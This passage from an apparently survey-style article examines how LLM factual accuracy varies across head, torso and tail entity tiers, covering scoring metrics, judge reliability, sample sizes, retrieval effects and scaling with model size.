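An additional guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-4 that threshold would be about 25% in the head and 14% in the tail. A model can therefore raise its score with less reliable guesses in tiers where its F1 is low, which makes F1 awkward to compare between tiers. Penalised scores such as A − H have the same threshold in every tier.

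### Should a wrong answer cost more than no answer?

Jackson and colleagues argue for penalizing wrong answers because, under plain accuracy, a guess may gain a point and can't lose one. Following Kalai and colleagues, they say that developers who train models against benchmarks scored this way reinforce overconfidence. Their results from November 2025 show that high accuracy can hide many wrong answers. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means that it answered almost half of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the best index score. A confident error is usually worse for someone relying on the answers than an admission of ignorance, so a penalty makes the score a fairer measure of a model's usefulness.

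The penalised score gives a worse picture of what a model has learned, because it can rise just because the model declines more often, even if its parameters contain the same facts. As Bang and colleagues point out, refusing when uncertain reduces hallucination but doesn't add factual knowledge. A program that answered "unsure" to every question would score 0 on A − H and beat Llama 2 in both tiers, although Llama 2 answered 16% of head questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their original results, a model that refused everything would have come fourth out of 36. A low hallucination rate is no better as evidence of knowledge. In the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

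Plain accuracy also depends on how cautious a model is. Sun's team compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with Vicuna, the same model trained further to follow instructions. Vicuna's accuracy was 9.2%, against 14.4% for LLaMA, and its missing rate was 28.2%, against 1.3%. Sun's team attribute the lower accuracy to Vicuna's greater caution. The additional training is unlikely to have erased a third of the facts that LLaMA could state. Refusals similarly complicate estimates of a model's size based on its knowledge.

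It therefore seems better to measure knowledge by asking for a best guess on every question and correcting separately for lucky guesses, and to measure reliability by letting the model decline and penalising errors. Some benchmarks use a compromise. *KGHaluBench*, whose questions each ask for three facts, gives one point out of three for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it would get more than one fact right on average. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its general ranking of models, with twice as much weight on accuracy. If a study reports A, H and M for each tier, readers can apply whatever penalty suits their purpose.

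### Exact match and model judges

All these scores depend on grading the answers correctly. The simplest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer. Sun's team added common variants, so "W Shakespeare" matches "William Shakespeare", but their main results use ChatGPT as the judge. They gave it the question, the reference answers and the model's reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. People who checked 840 of these decisions agreed with 98% of them.

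Exact match makes the drop between tiers look steeper than the judge does. GPT-4's accuracy was 31.1% in the head and 13.4% in the tail by exact match, compared with 40.3% and 19.0% according to the judge, so exact match missed 23% of the correct answers in the head and 29% in the tail. The difference is much larger for the smallest LLaMA model, which scored 10.4% in the head and 1.5% in the tail by exact match, a ratio of about seven to one. According to the judge, it scored 19.0% and 5.4%, a ratio of three and a half to one.

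The two methods rank models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 within a single tier and subject. Exact match is therefore reasonable for comparing models on the same questions, but it is a poor measure of how much worse a model does on obscure entities.

Even with 98% agreement, judging errors can distort tail scores proportionally more than head scores. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of all answers, those mistakes would make up about 5% of GPT-4's 40.3% score but a third of Llama 2's 6.1%. Some errors probably cancel out, but the actual effect is hard to know because Sun's team did not report agreement separately for each tier.

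To find the replies that are hardest to grade, Haas and colleagues had a model judge grade each reply ten times, at a setting that made its decisions more random, and read those whose grades varied most. Some replies gave the right answer but added other information. Others were close to the reference answer but didn't match it. For example, one gave 180 as the number of stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour, when the reference was 200. Other replies hedged. When asked for a Colombian footballer's full name, a model replied that it couldn't find him and listed possible reasons, and the judge was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt.

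Models are less confident in the tail, so they probably hedge more there, which likely makes errors in separating H from M more common too. In a strict example from the AA-Omniscience instructions, a model that says it doesn't know who devised a famous thought experiment, but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, gets "not attempted".

Haas and colleagues replaced a general rule about rounding with an explicit range of accepted values for each question with a numeric answer. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the judge accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. This change alone raised the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

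Judges also change over time. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its judge, a later Gemini model, with GPT-5.6 Luna. This switch, new judges for two other tests and an update to a fourth test together moved most models by less than a point on the company's overall index, although one gained 2.7 points. Longer answers are harder to grade. The two automatic checks in *KGHaluBench*, which grade replies of about 200 words, agreed with people 79% and 88% of the time.

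### Right answers at a coarser level

A reply can also be true but less specific than the reference. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "London" when the reference answer is the Barbican Centre, which is in London. Standard scoring marks the reply wrong, although the model evidently has some information about the subject.

The paper replaces the single reference answer with several, from specific to general, and scores a reply on both accuracy and informativeness. "London" would be accurate but less informative than "the Barbican Centre". It applies this method to EntityQuestions, the question set built from Wikipedia entities, and concludes that standard scoring may significantly underestimate what models know, especially about rare entities. If so, scores drop from head to tail partly because models know rare entities in less detail.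 For example, a model may know which country an obscure village is in but not which district.

Accepting general answers can inflate scores, because they are easier to guess. Even if a Polish village never appeared in a model's training data, the model can often infer from the name that the village is in Poland. If the grader accepts the country, the model gets credit for a fact it may only have inferred. This matters most in the tail, where the model is least likely to have learned the fact. Scoring informativeness separately shows how much of a tier's accuracy comes from broad answers. Comparing these answers with guesses based on the name alone would also help.

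An answer can also be marked wrong because it gives a different level of detail from the one the question asks for. Sun's team included an example in the judge's instructions that asks which country an Indian railway company is located in. The reference answer is "India", and the judge must mark "Maharashtra" wrong, although the company is in that state. A reader would probably conclude that the model knew the location but misread the question.

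### How many questions a tier needs

Even with perfect grading, a tier's score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If a tier has n independent questions and the model answers a share A of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 · √(A(1 − A) / n).

The table gives the margin in percentage points for three of the accuracies above.

| Accuracy | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 6,000 questions |
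|---|---|---|---|
| 40.3% (GPT-4, head) | ±6.8 | ±3.0 | ±1.2 |
| 19.0% (GPT-4, tail) | ±5.4 | ±2.4 | ±1.0 |
| 6.1% (Llama 2, tail) | ±3.3 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |

*Head-to-Tail* has about 6,000 questions per tier across all subjects, and about 1,000 per tier for each of films, books and academic subjects. With only 200 questions, Llama 2's accuracy in the tail could be from about 3% to 9%. The difference between two tiers is less certain than either score. GPT-4 scored 40.3% in the head and 33.4% in the torso, a gap of 6.9 points. The margin on that gap would be 9.4 points with 200 questions per tier, so chance alone could explain it, but 4.2 points with 1,000.

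Measuring accuracy when answering requires even larger samples, because the metric excludes questions the model declined. GPT-4 attempted about 35% of tail questions, so 200 tail questions would produce only 70 answers and a margin of error of nearly 12 points. A test of that size could not reliably detect the fall from 63% to 54%.

Breaking results down by topic causes the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues published 600 questions, a tenth of their original set, and warned that these were too few for reliable results on separate domains or topics. The 42 topics average about 14 questions each, which gives a margin of error of 26 points at 50% accuracy.

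The formula assumes the questions are independent, which isn't quite true of questions made from templates. All the book questions in *Head-to-Tail* come from four templates, so if a model misunderstands one of them, the mistake affects hundreds of answers. Asking the same questions again doesn't solve this. Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on several models and found the index hardly changed, and WikiProfile takes the majority grade over eight responses to each question. Repetition reduces the randomness in a model's replies, but a different sample of obscure entities could still produce a different score.

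## What tiered question sets found, with and without retrieval

In 2023 Sun and colleagues ran *Head-to-Tail* on 16 models, from open ones with 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4. Averaged over all subjects, every model was most accurate on head entities and least accurate on tail entities. Overall scores were low, with GPT-4 answering 31% of the questions correctly, ChatGPT 20% and the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA 18%.

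### Accuracy by subject

The fall from head to tail differed greatly between subjects.

| Questions | GPT-4, head | GPT-4, torso | GPT-4, tail | Llama 2, head | Llama 2, torso | Llama 2, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% | 39.2% | 33.9% | 10.7% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Academic subjects | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
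| DBpedia | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 did almost as well on torso films as on head films, but got only 11% right in the tail. On DBpedia questions, its accuracy fell about ten points from head to torso and again from torso to tail, where it still got 27% right. The film tail was probably harder because IMDb lists millions of titles and people with very few votes, whereas DBpedia takes its entities from Wikipedia, so even the obscure ones usually have an article that could have been in the training data. On books, GPT-4 scored 1.5 points higher in the torso than in the head, but with 1,000 questions per tier that difference could easily be chance.

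Academic questions were the hardest for GPT-4 in every tier. It did worse on head questions about academia than on tail questions about books or from DBpedia. Sun's team describe academia as a long-tail subject, since even a much-cited article is little known outside its field. An entity's tier is relative to others of the same type, so the head of one collection can be more obscure than the tail of another. GPT-4 declined about 74% of the academic head questions and answered 61% of the rest correctly, compared with 80% of the head film questions it attempted.

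Even on the tenth of head questions about the most popular entities, GPT-4 answered only 46% correctly and 21% wrongly, and declined the rest. Llama 2 answered 19% correctly. GPT-4's accuracy on these questions varied widely by subject, with 63.5% for films and 25.3% for academic questions.

Accuracy also depends on which facts a benchmark asks about. Sun's team had kept every relation that allowed a reasonable factual question, even if few people would ask it. When they counted only the relations that users were more likely to ask about, accuracy on books rose from 21.3% to 39.1% for GPT-4 and from 16.3% to 32.3% for the largest LLaMA model. There were only four book templates, so leaving any of them out changes the test a lot. GPT-4's scores on films and academic subjects rose by only one or two points. Accuracy still generally declined from head to tail.

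The popularity of the relation affected accuracy much less than the popularity of the entity. On the DBpedia questions, 13 of the 16 models did better on popular relations than on rare ones, by between half a point and six points. The exceptions were ChatGPT and two of the LLaMA models. GPT-4's gap was six points, compared with 20 points between head and tail entities in the same question set. Besides the overlap between rare relations and famous entities, Sun's team suggest that a relation's name usually explains what it means. A model can therefore interpret a question about a rare relation, and whether it can answer depends more on how much of its training text was about the entity.

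### What the average represents

GPT-4's overall score on films is the plain average of its three tier scores:

(59.3 + 55.0 + 10.9) / 3 = 41.7%.

Suppose that every person on IMDb counted once instead. The head then has a weight of 0.48%, the torso 1.21% and the tail 98.31%, and the score becomes

0.0048 × 59.3 + 0.0121 × 55.0 + 0.9831 × 10.9 ≈ 11.7%.

The film questions are about titles as well as people, but using the shares for titles gives a similar result, 10.9%. The table shows the same calculation for two other subjects.

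| Questions | Equal weight for each tier | Equal weight for each entity |
|---|---|---|
| Films (shares of IMDb people) | 41.7% | 11.7% |
| DBpedia | 37.1% | 29.0% |
| Books | 21.3% | 17.4% |

Films go from GPT-4's best subject in this table to its worst, although none of its answers have changed.

The 12% estimates how often GPT-4 would be right about someone picked at random from the database. That is the relevant figure for anyone hoping to replace the database with a model, a possibility Sun's team raise in their subtitle. The 42% is closer to what a film fan would experience, because fans mostly ask about things that many people have watched and rated. For DBpedia, where the popularity score is a count of facts, weighting the tiers equally reflects where the recorded facts are concentrated, which may have little to do with what readers want to know.

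Even for films, equal weights only approximate weighting by traffic, because a random draw from the tail mostly picks films near the bottom in popularity, while many of the tail's votes belong to those near the top. If accuracy rises with popularity within the tail, weighting by votes would put GPT-4's tail score above 10.9%. If that score were as high as the torso's 55.0%, GPT-4's average would be 56.4%. The true traffic-weighted score could therefore be anywhere between about 42% and 56%, or slightly higher if the most popular films in the head also got their full weight.

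Votes are also an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot, and people ask some kinds of question far more than others. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for systems that search before answering, measured how this uneven mix of questions affects scores. It scored five commercial systems on truthfulness, giving one point for a correct answer, half a point for one with minor errors and minus one for a wrong answer. ChatGPT Plus and Meta's assistant for smart glasses both scored 41%. Weighting each type of question by how often it occurs in real use raised Meta's assistant to 51% and ChatGPT Plus only to about 42%.

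### PopQA's sliding scale

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA, which has no tiers to weight. For each model, it compared the logarithm of each subject's page views with whether the model answered the question correctly. The prompt did not invite models to say they were unsure, and an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The scores therefore reflect models' best guesses more than those from *Head-to-Tail* do. The best model, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered 35% of the questions correctly.

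The correlation between log popularity and correctness was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Because correctness can only be 0 or 1, the correlation has a simple form:

r = ((μ_right − μ_wrong) / σ) · √(A(1 − A)).

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average log popularity of the questions the model got right and wrong, σ is the standard deviation of log popularity, and A is accuracy. With A = 0.35, a correlation of 0.4 means that log popularity was on average 0.84 standard deviations higher for the questions the model got right than for those it got wrong. That is a large difference, but the model still got many questions about popular subjects wrong and some about obscure subjects right.

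If a model has learned few facts about any subject, its accuracy can't fall much as subjects become more obscure, so a low correlation between popularity and accuracy doesn't mean that the small model handles obscure subjects well.

The correlation also varied by relation. It was high in the larger models for directors, authors and occupations, which are hard to guess. It was low for countries and sports, where accuracy was high anyway because the answer can often be guessed from the subject's name. For countries, accuracy showed no trend with popularity in any model that Mallen's team plotted. On EntityQuestions, the correlation for capitals was negative because the names of many obscure subjects contain the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce. A question set with many answers that can be guessed from names will show a smaller drop in accuracy between tiers, even if the models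 have learned no more about tail entities.

### What retrieval fixes and breaks

Mallen's team then gave the models a Wikipedia paragraph with each question, using the top result from one of two search methods. BM25 matches keywords, while Contriever uses a neural network to find passages with a similar meaning. With Contriever, davinci-003's accuracy rose by a net seven points, though the gains on some questions and the losses on others were each larger than that.

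| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected the answers to 17% of the questions and made the answers to 10% wrong. Whether it helped or hurt depended mostly on the quality of the search. The paragraph Contriever retrieved contained the reference answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but only 14% of those it made wrong. Many of the bad paragraphs were about a different entity with the same name. When asked who directed the film *Black*, davinci-003 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali without retrieval, but answered Noel Black after reading a paragraph about that director.

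The figures for the four groups also show how much a bad paragraph lowers accuracy. When the paragraph contained the answer, which happened for 42% of the questions, accuracy rose from 51% to 84%. When it didn't, accuracy fell from 22% to about 10%. The model could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of paragraph.

This helps to explain why retrieval is most useful in the tail. Let A be a model's closed-book accuracy, f the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes and b the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks. The change in accuracy is

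(1 − A)·f − A·b,

which is positive when A is below f / (f + b). For davinci-003 with Contriever, f is 26% and b is 29%, so the break-even point is a closed-book accuracy of about 47%. If both rates were the same at every level of popularity, retrieval would help on subjects where the model got fewer than 47% of the answers right and hurt on the rest. In practice the rates vary. BM25 did better than Contriever on the least popular entities, for example, although Contriever did better overall. But the pattern that Mallen's team observed was similar, with large gains on obscure subjects and no gain or a loss on popular ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and Contriever beat davinci-003 without retrieval.

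### Searching only below a threshold

Mallen's team used this pattern to design adaptive retrieval, which searches only if the subject's page views are below a threshold and otherwise relies on the model alone. They set a separate threshold for each relation by trying the possible values on 75% of the questions and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. They tested the thresholds on the other 25% and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

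The best version of adaptive retrieval reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background paragraph before answering. Adaptive retrieval also halved the cost of using GPT-3, because the model had less text to read. With BM25, davinci-003 needed a search for only 40% of the questions. The smallest models searched almost every time and gained little from the threshold, as one would expect from the break-even formula, given their low closed-book accuracy. Even a perfect choice between davinci-003's own answer and its answer with Contriever would have scored only 51%, because both were wrong on the other 49% of questions.

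The threshold does not apply in every setting. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested six models on Bengali cultural terms and split the results into five groups by popularity. Accuracy generally rose with popularity, but giving the models relevant context helped in every group, so the paper concludes that adaptive retrieval is unsuitable for Bengali. Context may have helped even with popular terms because the models know those terms too poorly to reach the break-even point.

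Looking up every answer can also introduce errors on tail questions. Many recent papers score their systems on only 1,399 PopQA questions, about entities whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a week, according to *KARLA* (2026). A score "on PopQA" may therefore cover only the tail, in which case it isn't comparable with the 35% that davinci-003 achieved on the full set. *Co-LMLM* (2026) used this subset to test a small model that decides when to look something up. The model answered 50.6% correctly. Forcing it to look up every answer corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, a net gain of less than three points.

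*Co-LMLM* examined 45 of its model's errors. In 32, the lookup returned the wrong information, and in 12, the model failed to look up the right thing. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the answer but didn't use it. Some of the failed lookups involved ambiguous questions, such as one about the author of *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books. *RPDR* (2026), which trains search systems on artificial questions about rare entities, found a related difficulty, which is that many of these entities have names that differ only slightly in spelling.

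### CRAG's tiers with and without search

*CRAG* has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. Yang and colleagues built 1,984 of them from knowledge graphs and labelled these by tier, with 661 in the head, 658 in the torso and 665 in the tail. The rest have no tier label and came from people who wrote down things they might search for. Each question comes with up to 50 saved web pages and access to a simulated knowledge graph, so all systems search the same material.

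Yang and colleagues reported truthfulness for each tier, which in their automatic grading is A − H. Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo scored 21% in the head, 11% in the torso and 8% in the tail. With a simple form of retrieval, which put search results into the prompt until the space ran out, truthfulness fell to about 17% in the head but rose to about 18% in the torso and 14% in the tail, leaving the three tiers nearly level.

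This matches the earlier finding from PopQA but only weakly confirms it, because the test used about 200 questions per tier, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly nine points. Over all the questions, including those without a tier, retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 33.5% to 43.6% but more than doubled its wrong-answer rate, from 13.5% to 30.1%, so truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 13.4%. Truthfulness on the tiered questions rose about three points on average, so the untiered questions must account for the loss.

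*KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *CRAG* and *Head-to-Tail*, reports accuracy by tier. Its method identifies the entity a question is about, collects facts about it and its neighbours from a knowledge graph, removes the irrelevant relations and has a model answer from what is left. The researchers tested the method on 578 of CRAG's knowledge-graph questions and on 375 DBpedia questions from each tier of *Head-to-Tail*. They also tested two models without retrieval.

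| System | CRAG, head | CRAG, torso | CRAG, tail | DBpedia, head | DBpedia, torso | DBpedia, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 40.1% | 35.5% | 26.6% | 61.3% | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, closed-book | 39.0% | 30.5% | 22.3% | 62.9% | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| KERAG, with retrieval | 75.4% | 73.4% | 70.7% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower on tail entities than on head entities in *CRAG*, and 24 points lower in DBpedia. KERAG scored five points lower on tail entities in *CRAG* but slightly higher on them in DBpedia. *KERAG* attributes the lower head score in DBpedia to the ambiguous names of head entities and the large number of facts recorded about them, which makes the relevant fact harder to find.

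The closed-book scores on *CRAG* are low partly because of factors unrelated to popularity. Among the knowledge-graph questions that *KERAG* used for training and testing, about 37% have answers that change within seconds or days, such as a share price or the time of a match. A model without search can rarely answer these, whichever tier they come from. Other questions require comparing entities or adding things up. The DBpedia questions are mostly simple, with stable answers, so they are better evidence of which facts a model has stored.

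Retrieval also raised the number of wrong answers on *CRAG*. KERAG answered about 20% of the questions wrongly, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, mainly because it attempted many more. Its truthfulness was still higher, at 53% compared with 25%.

### Why a score with search measures something else

A closed-book score depends on what a model has learned and can state. When a system searches, its score also depends on whether the collection contains the fact, whether the search finds it and whether the model copies it correctly. On tail questions from DBpedia, KERAG answered 92.5% correctly using a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o answered 37.6% correctly from memory. KERAG searched DBpedia itself, and the search returned the required answer 95% of the time, so its higher score almost certainly does not mean that the small model had learned more about obscure entities.

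Some answers count as correct even though the search found the wrong entity. PopQA includes a question about which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. Without search, davinci-003 answered France. Contriever then returned a paragraph about an American basketball player called Jonas Pierre, and the model answered "the United States", which was marked correct.

A misleading paragraph from search can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. A tier's score with search can therefore be higher or lower than its score without search. The score with search is the better measure for someone choosing a system to use, but differences between tiers may come from the search engine or the document collection.

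An accuracy gap between popular and obscure entities often remains when the collection is less complete than KERAG's. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a retrieval system correctly answered 74.3% of questions about images for entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. Another retrieval system had a similar gap, 31 points instead of 33. The paper takes this as confirmation that the limitation lies in the collection, but only 26% of the 1,200 errors that the researchers examined involved an entity missing from Wikipedia and Wikidata. In another 12%, the entity was present but the search missed it. Both systems also had to identify the subject of each question from a picture, which is probably harder for obscure subjects.

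In some fields, many entities are missing from Wikidata. For *KE-MHISTO*, Graciotti, Piano and colleagues (2025) had people mark every named entity in samples of nineteenth-century music journals. About 30% of those in the English journals and 28% in the Italian ones had no Wikidata entry. Tiers based on Wikidata or Wikipedia leave out such entities, so even their tails contain only entities that someone chose to record. Graciotti and colleagues concluded that retrieval only partly solved the problem for the questions in their benchmark, which they based on Wikipedia articles.

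### The same pattern in newer models

*KERAG* appears to have the most recent detailed figures for short answers in all three tiers, and its closed-book models date from 2024. On DBpedia, GPT-4o scored 10 to 15 points higher in each tier than GPT-4 had in 2023, although the two teams used different samples, prompts and judges. The gap between head and tail was 20 points for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-4o.

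The low accuracy on famous entities is the least secure of the older findings, because even for GPT-4 it depended heavily on the questions. In *ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of questions about people's lives, GPT-4 answered more than 90% correctly for the most popular people and about 65% for the least popular. Its score for the most popular people was roughly double the 46% it got in 2023 on the top tenth of the *Head-to-Tail* head. The 46% is therefore not a general limit on what models know about famous subjects, and it is an even poorer guide to current models.

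The order of the tiers has held up better. In *ADAM*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15 to 20 points higher on the most popular people than on the least popular, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 20% to between 50% and 60%. Retrieval brought most of the closed models' scores above 95% but did not entirely remove the gap between popular and obscure people. For long answers, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* reports GPT-5 factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 in the head and 0.50 to 0.63 in the tail. Giordano and Razniewski found a mixed result for GPT-5.4, which covered more of the reference facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements about them were accurate.

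The finding that retrieval hurts on popular entities is less general. It held for davinci-003 with one paragraph and possibly for GPT-4 Turbo on *CRAG*, but KERAG scored 27 points higher on head entities in DBpedia than GPT-4o did from memory. With better search, retrieval spoils a smaller share of right answers and corrects a larger share of wrong ones, so it helps with more popular entities. The more a model already knows about head entities, the better the search must be for retrieval to help with them. The popularity threshold for using retrieval therefore depends on both the model and the search engine, and one chosen for GPT-3 and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia is of little use for a current system.

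Additional training can also widen the gap between popular and obscure entities. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trained six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with rewards based on how often entities appear together in a large collection of text, then tested them on PopQA. All six improved most on the most popular quarter of entities, where accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points, compared with 7.0 points in the least popular quarter.

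## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Larger models generally answer more factual questions correctly, but the additional correct answers could be about obscure entities or mostly about famous ones that smaller models cover incompletely. Early studies suggested that accuracy on tail entities improved little with size. Results from a 2026 benchmark, which covers a much wider range of model sizes, suggest that accuracy on head, torso and tail entities improves at different stages as models grow.

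### Early studies of model size

Mallen's team compared models of different sizes on PopQA in 2022. Accuracy rose with size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views but stayed roughly level for less popular ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. On all of PopQA, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 25% and davinci-003 scored 35%, so accuracy on the other 10,000 or so questions must have risen from about 29% to 41%. The team concluded that larger models can reliably learn facts about somewhat less popular entities, but that no model of practical size would reliably learn facts about entities far into the tail. GPT-3 differed from the other models in more than size. It came from another developer, and to save money, the team left out the 15 example questions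 that they included in the other models' prompts.

Sun and colleagues had a cleaner comparison in the LLaMA models, which come from one developer.

| LLaMA model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 19.0% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| 13 billion | 22.0% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| 33 billion | 26.0% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| 65 billion | 25.9% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on head entities and 3.4 points on tail entities as model size increased from 7 to 33 billion parameters. The relative gain was larger for tail entities, at 63% compared with 37% for head entities. Doubling the size from there, with the same training data, brought no improvement in any tier. Sun's team took this as evidence that once a model is large enough, the amount of training text matters more than the number of parameters.

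Differences in how often models decline to answer can also hide the effect of size. The accuracy of Falcon, another open model, rose only from 9.5% to 10.8% between its 7-billion-parameter and 40-billion-parameter versions. But the larger version declined 48% of the questions and the smaller one 33%, so accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 14% to 21%.

Kandpal and colleagues reported the most pessimistic result. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size for rare questions in Natural Questions, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). They then extended the line to estimate how large a BLOOM model would have to be to match people, or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a quadrillion parameters (10^15) as an example, while their detailed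 analysis gives more than a quintillion (10^18).

Even the lower figure, about 10^18 parameters, is about 5,700 times the size of the largest model measured, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to the slope. If a model needs 50 more points of accuracy and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, it must grow 100,000-fold. If it gains 8 points instead, it must grow 1.8 million-fold. The calculation also assumes that each tenfold increase keeps adding the same number of points.

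### Tiers defined by models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers 201 models, the smallest with 135 million parameters. Its author, Bojie Li, wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 generated most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. The harder ones come mainly from Wikidata and from databases of computer science research. When a question is about a computer scientist, the model must name the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. These questions make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, so scores on those tiers partly measure how much a model knows about computer scientists.

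Li sampled entities at different levels of page views or citations, but assigned questions to the final tiers by which of six reference models answered them correctly. From smallest to largest, the models are Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7.6 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 32 billion and 235 billion, Kimi K2.5 with about a trillion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. A question's tier is the position in this order of the smallest model that answers it correctly, so a question that the first two models miss and the third answers goes into tier 3. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six missed.

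Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Li argues that this pattern usually means the question is ambiguous, but the smaller model's training data may instead have covered the fact better. Dropping these questions makes knowledge appear to increase more consistently with model size than it does.

The tiers therefore measure difficulty for models, which is related to popularity but not the same. Among the computer scientists, the median citation count falls from 6,859 in tier 3 to 325 in tier 7. But tier 3 also includes a question about the year of the Battle of Hastings, which is well known.

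### From a score to a size

A model's overall score is the plain average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero, and naming a researcher's area without any supporting detail earns half a point. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models whose sizes are known:

A = 0.159 · log10(N) + 0.242,

where A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 0.159, or about 16 percentage points. The line predicts a score of 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. R² is 0.910, so the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

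The same formula can turn the score of a closed model into an estimate of its size. Li's reasoning is that a model can store only a few bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts must have more parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Rearranging the formula gives

log10(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67,

and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters.

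Li's estimates of model size have a large margin of error. The 90% range runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, or 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to only eight points in score. When Li predicted each open model's size using only the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Other differences between individual models can therefore easily mask a twofold difference in size, like that between the two largest LLaMA models.

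Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Among these, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number in use, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the parameters. But Sturb and LawrenceC think R² exaggerates the difference, because the numbers of parameters in use all fall within a narrow range. They re-analysed the first version of the benchmark in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

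### Which tiers improve with size

The table shows accuracy by tier in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* for four open models of increasing size and three closed ones.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
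| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 64% | 23% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 59% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |

Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, most of the improvement is in tiers 2 to 4, and tier 5 barely changes. Between 8 and 70 billion, tier 4 gains 45 points and tier 5 gains 27. Between 70 and 671 billion, tier 5 gains another 34 points, while tiers 1 and 2 have no room left to improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 family shows a similar pattern, although the company hasn't disclosed the models' sizes. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano scored 99%, 89% and 75% in tier 3, but 80%, 25% and 5% in tier 5.

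This affects how to interpret the PopQA result. Size made almost no difference on tier 5 among models with up to 8 billion parameters, so a study that stopped there would have missed its effect in larger models.

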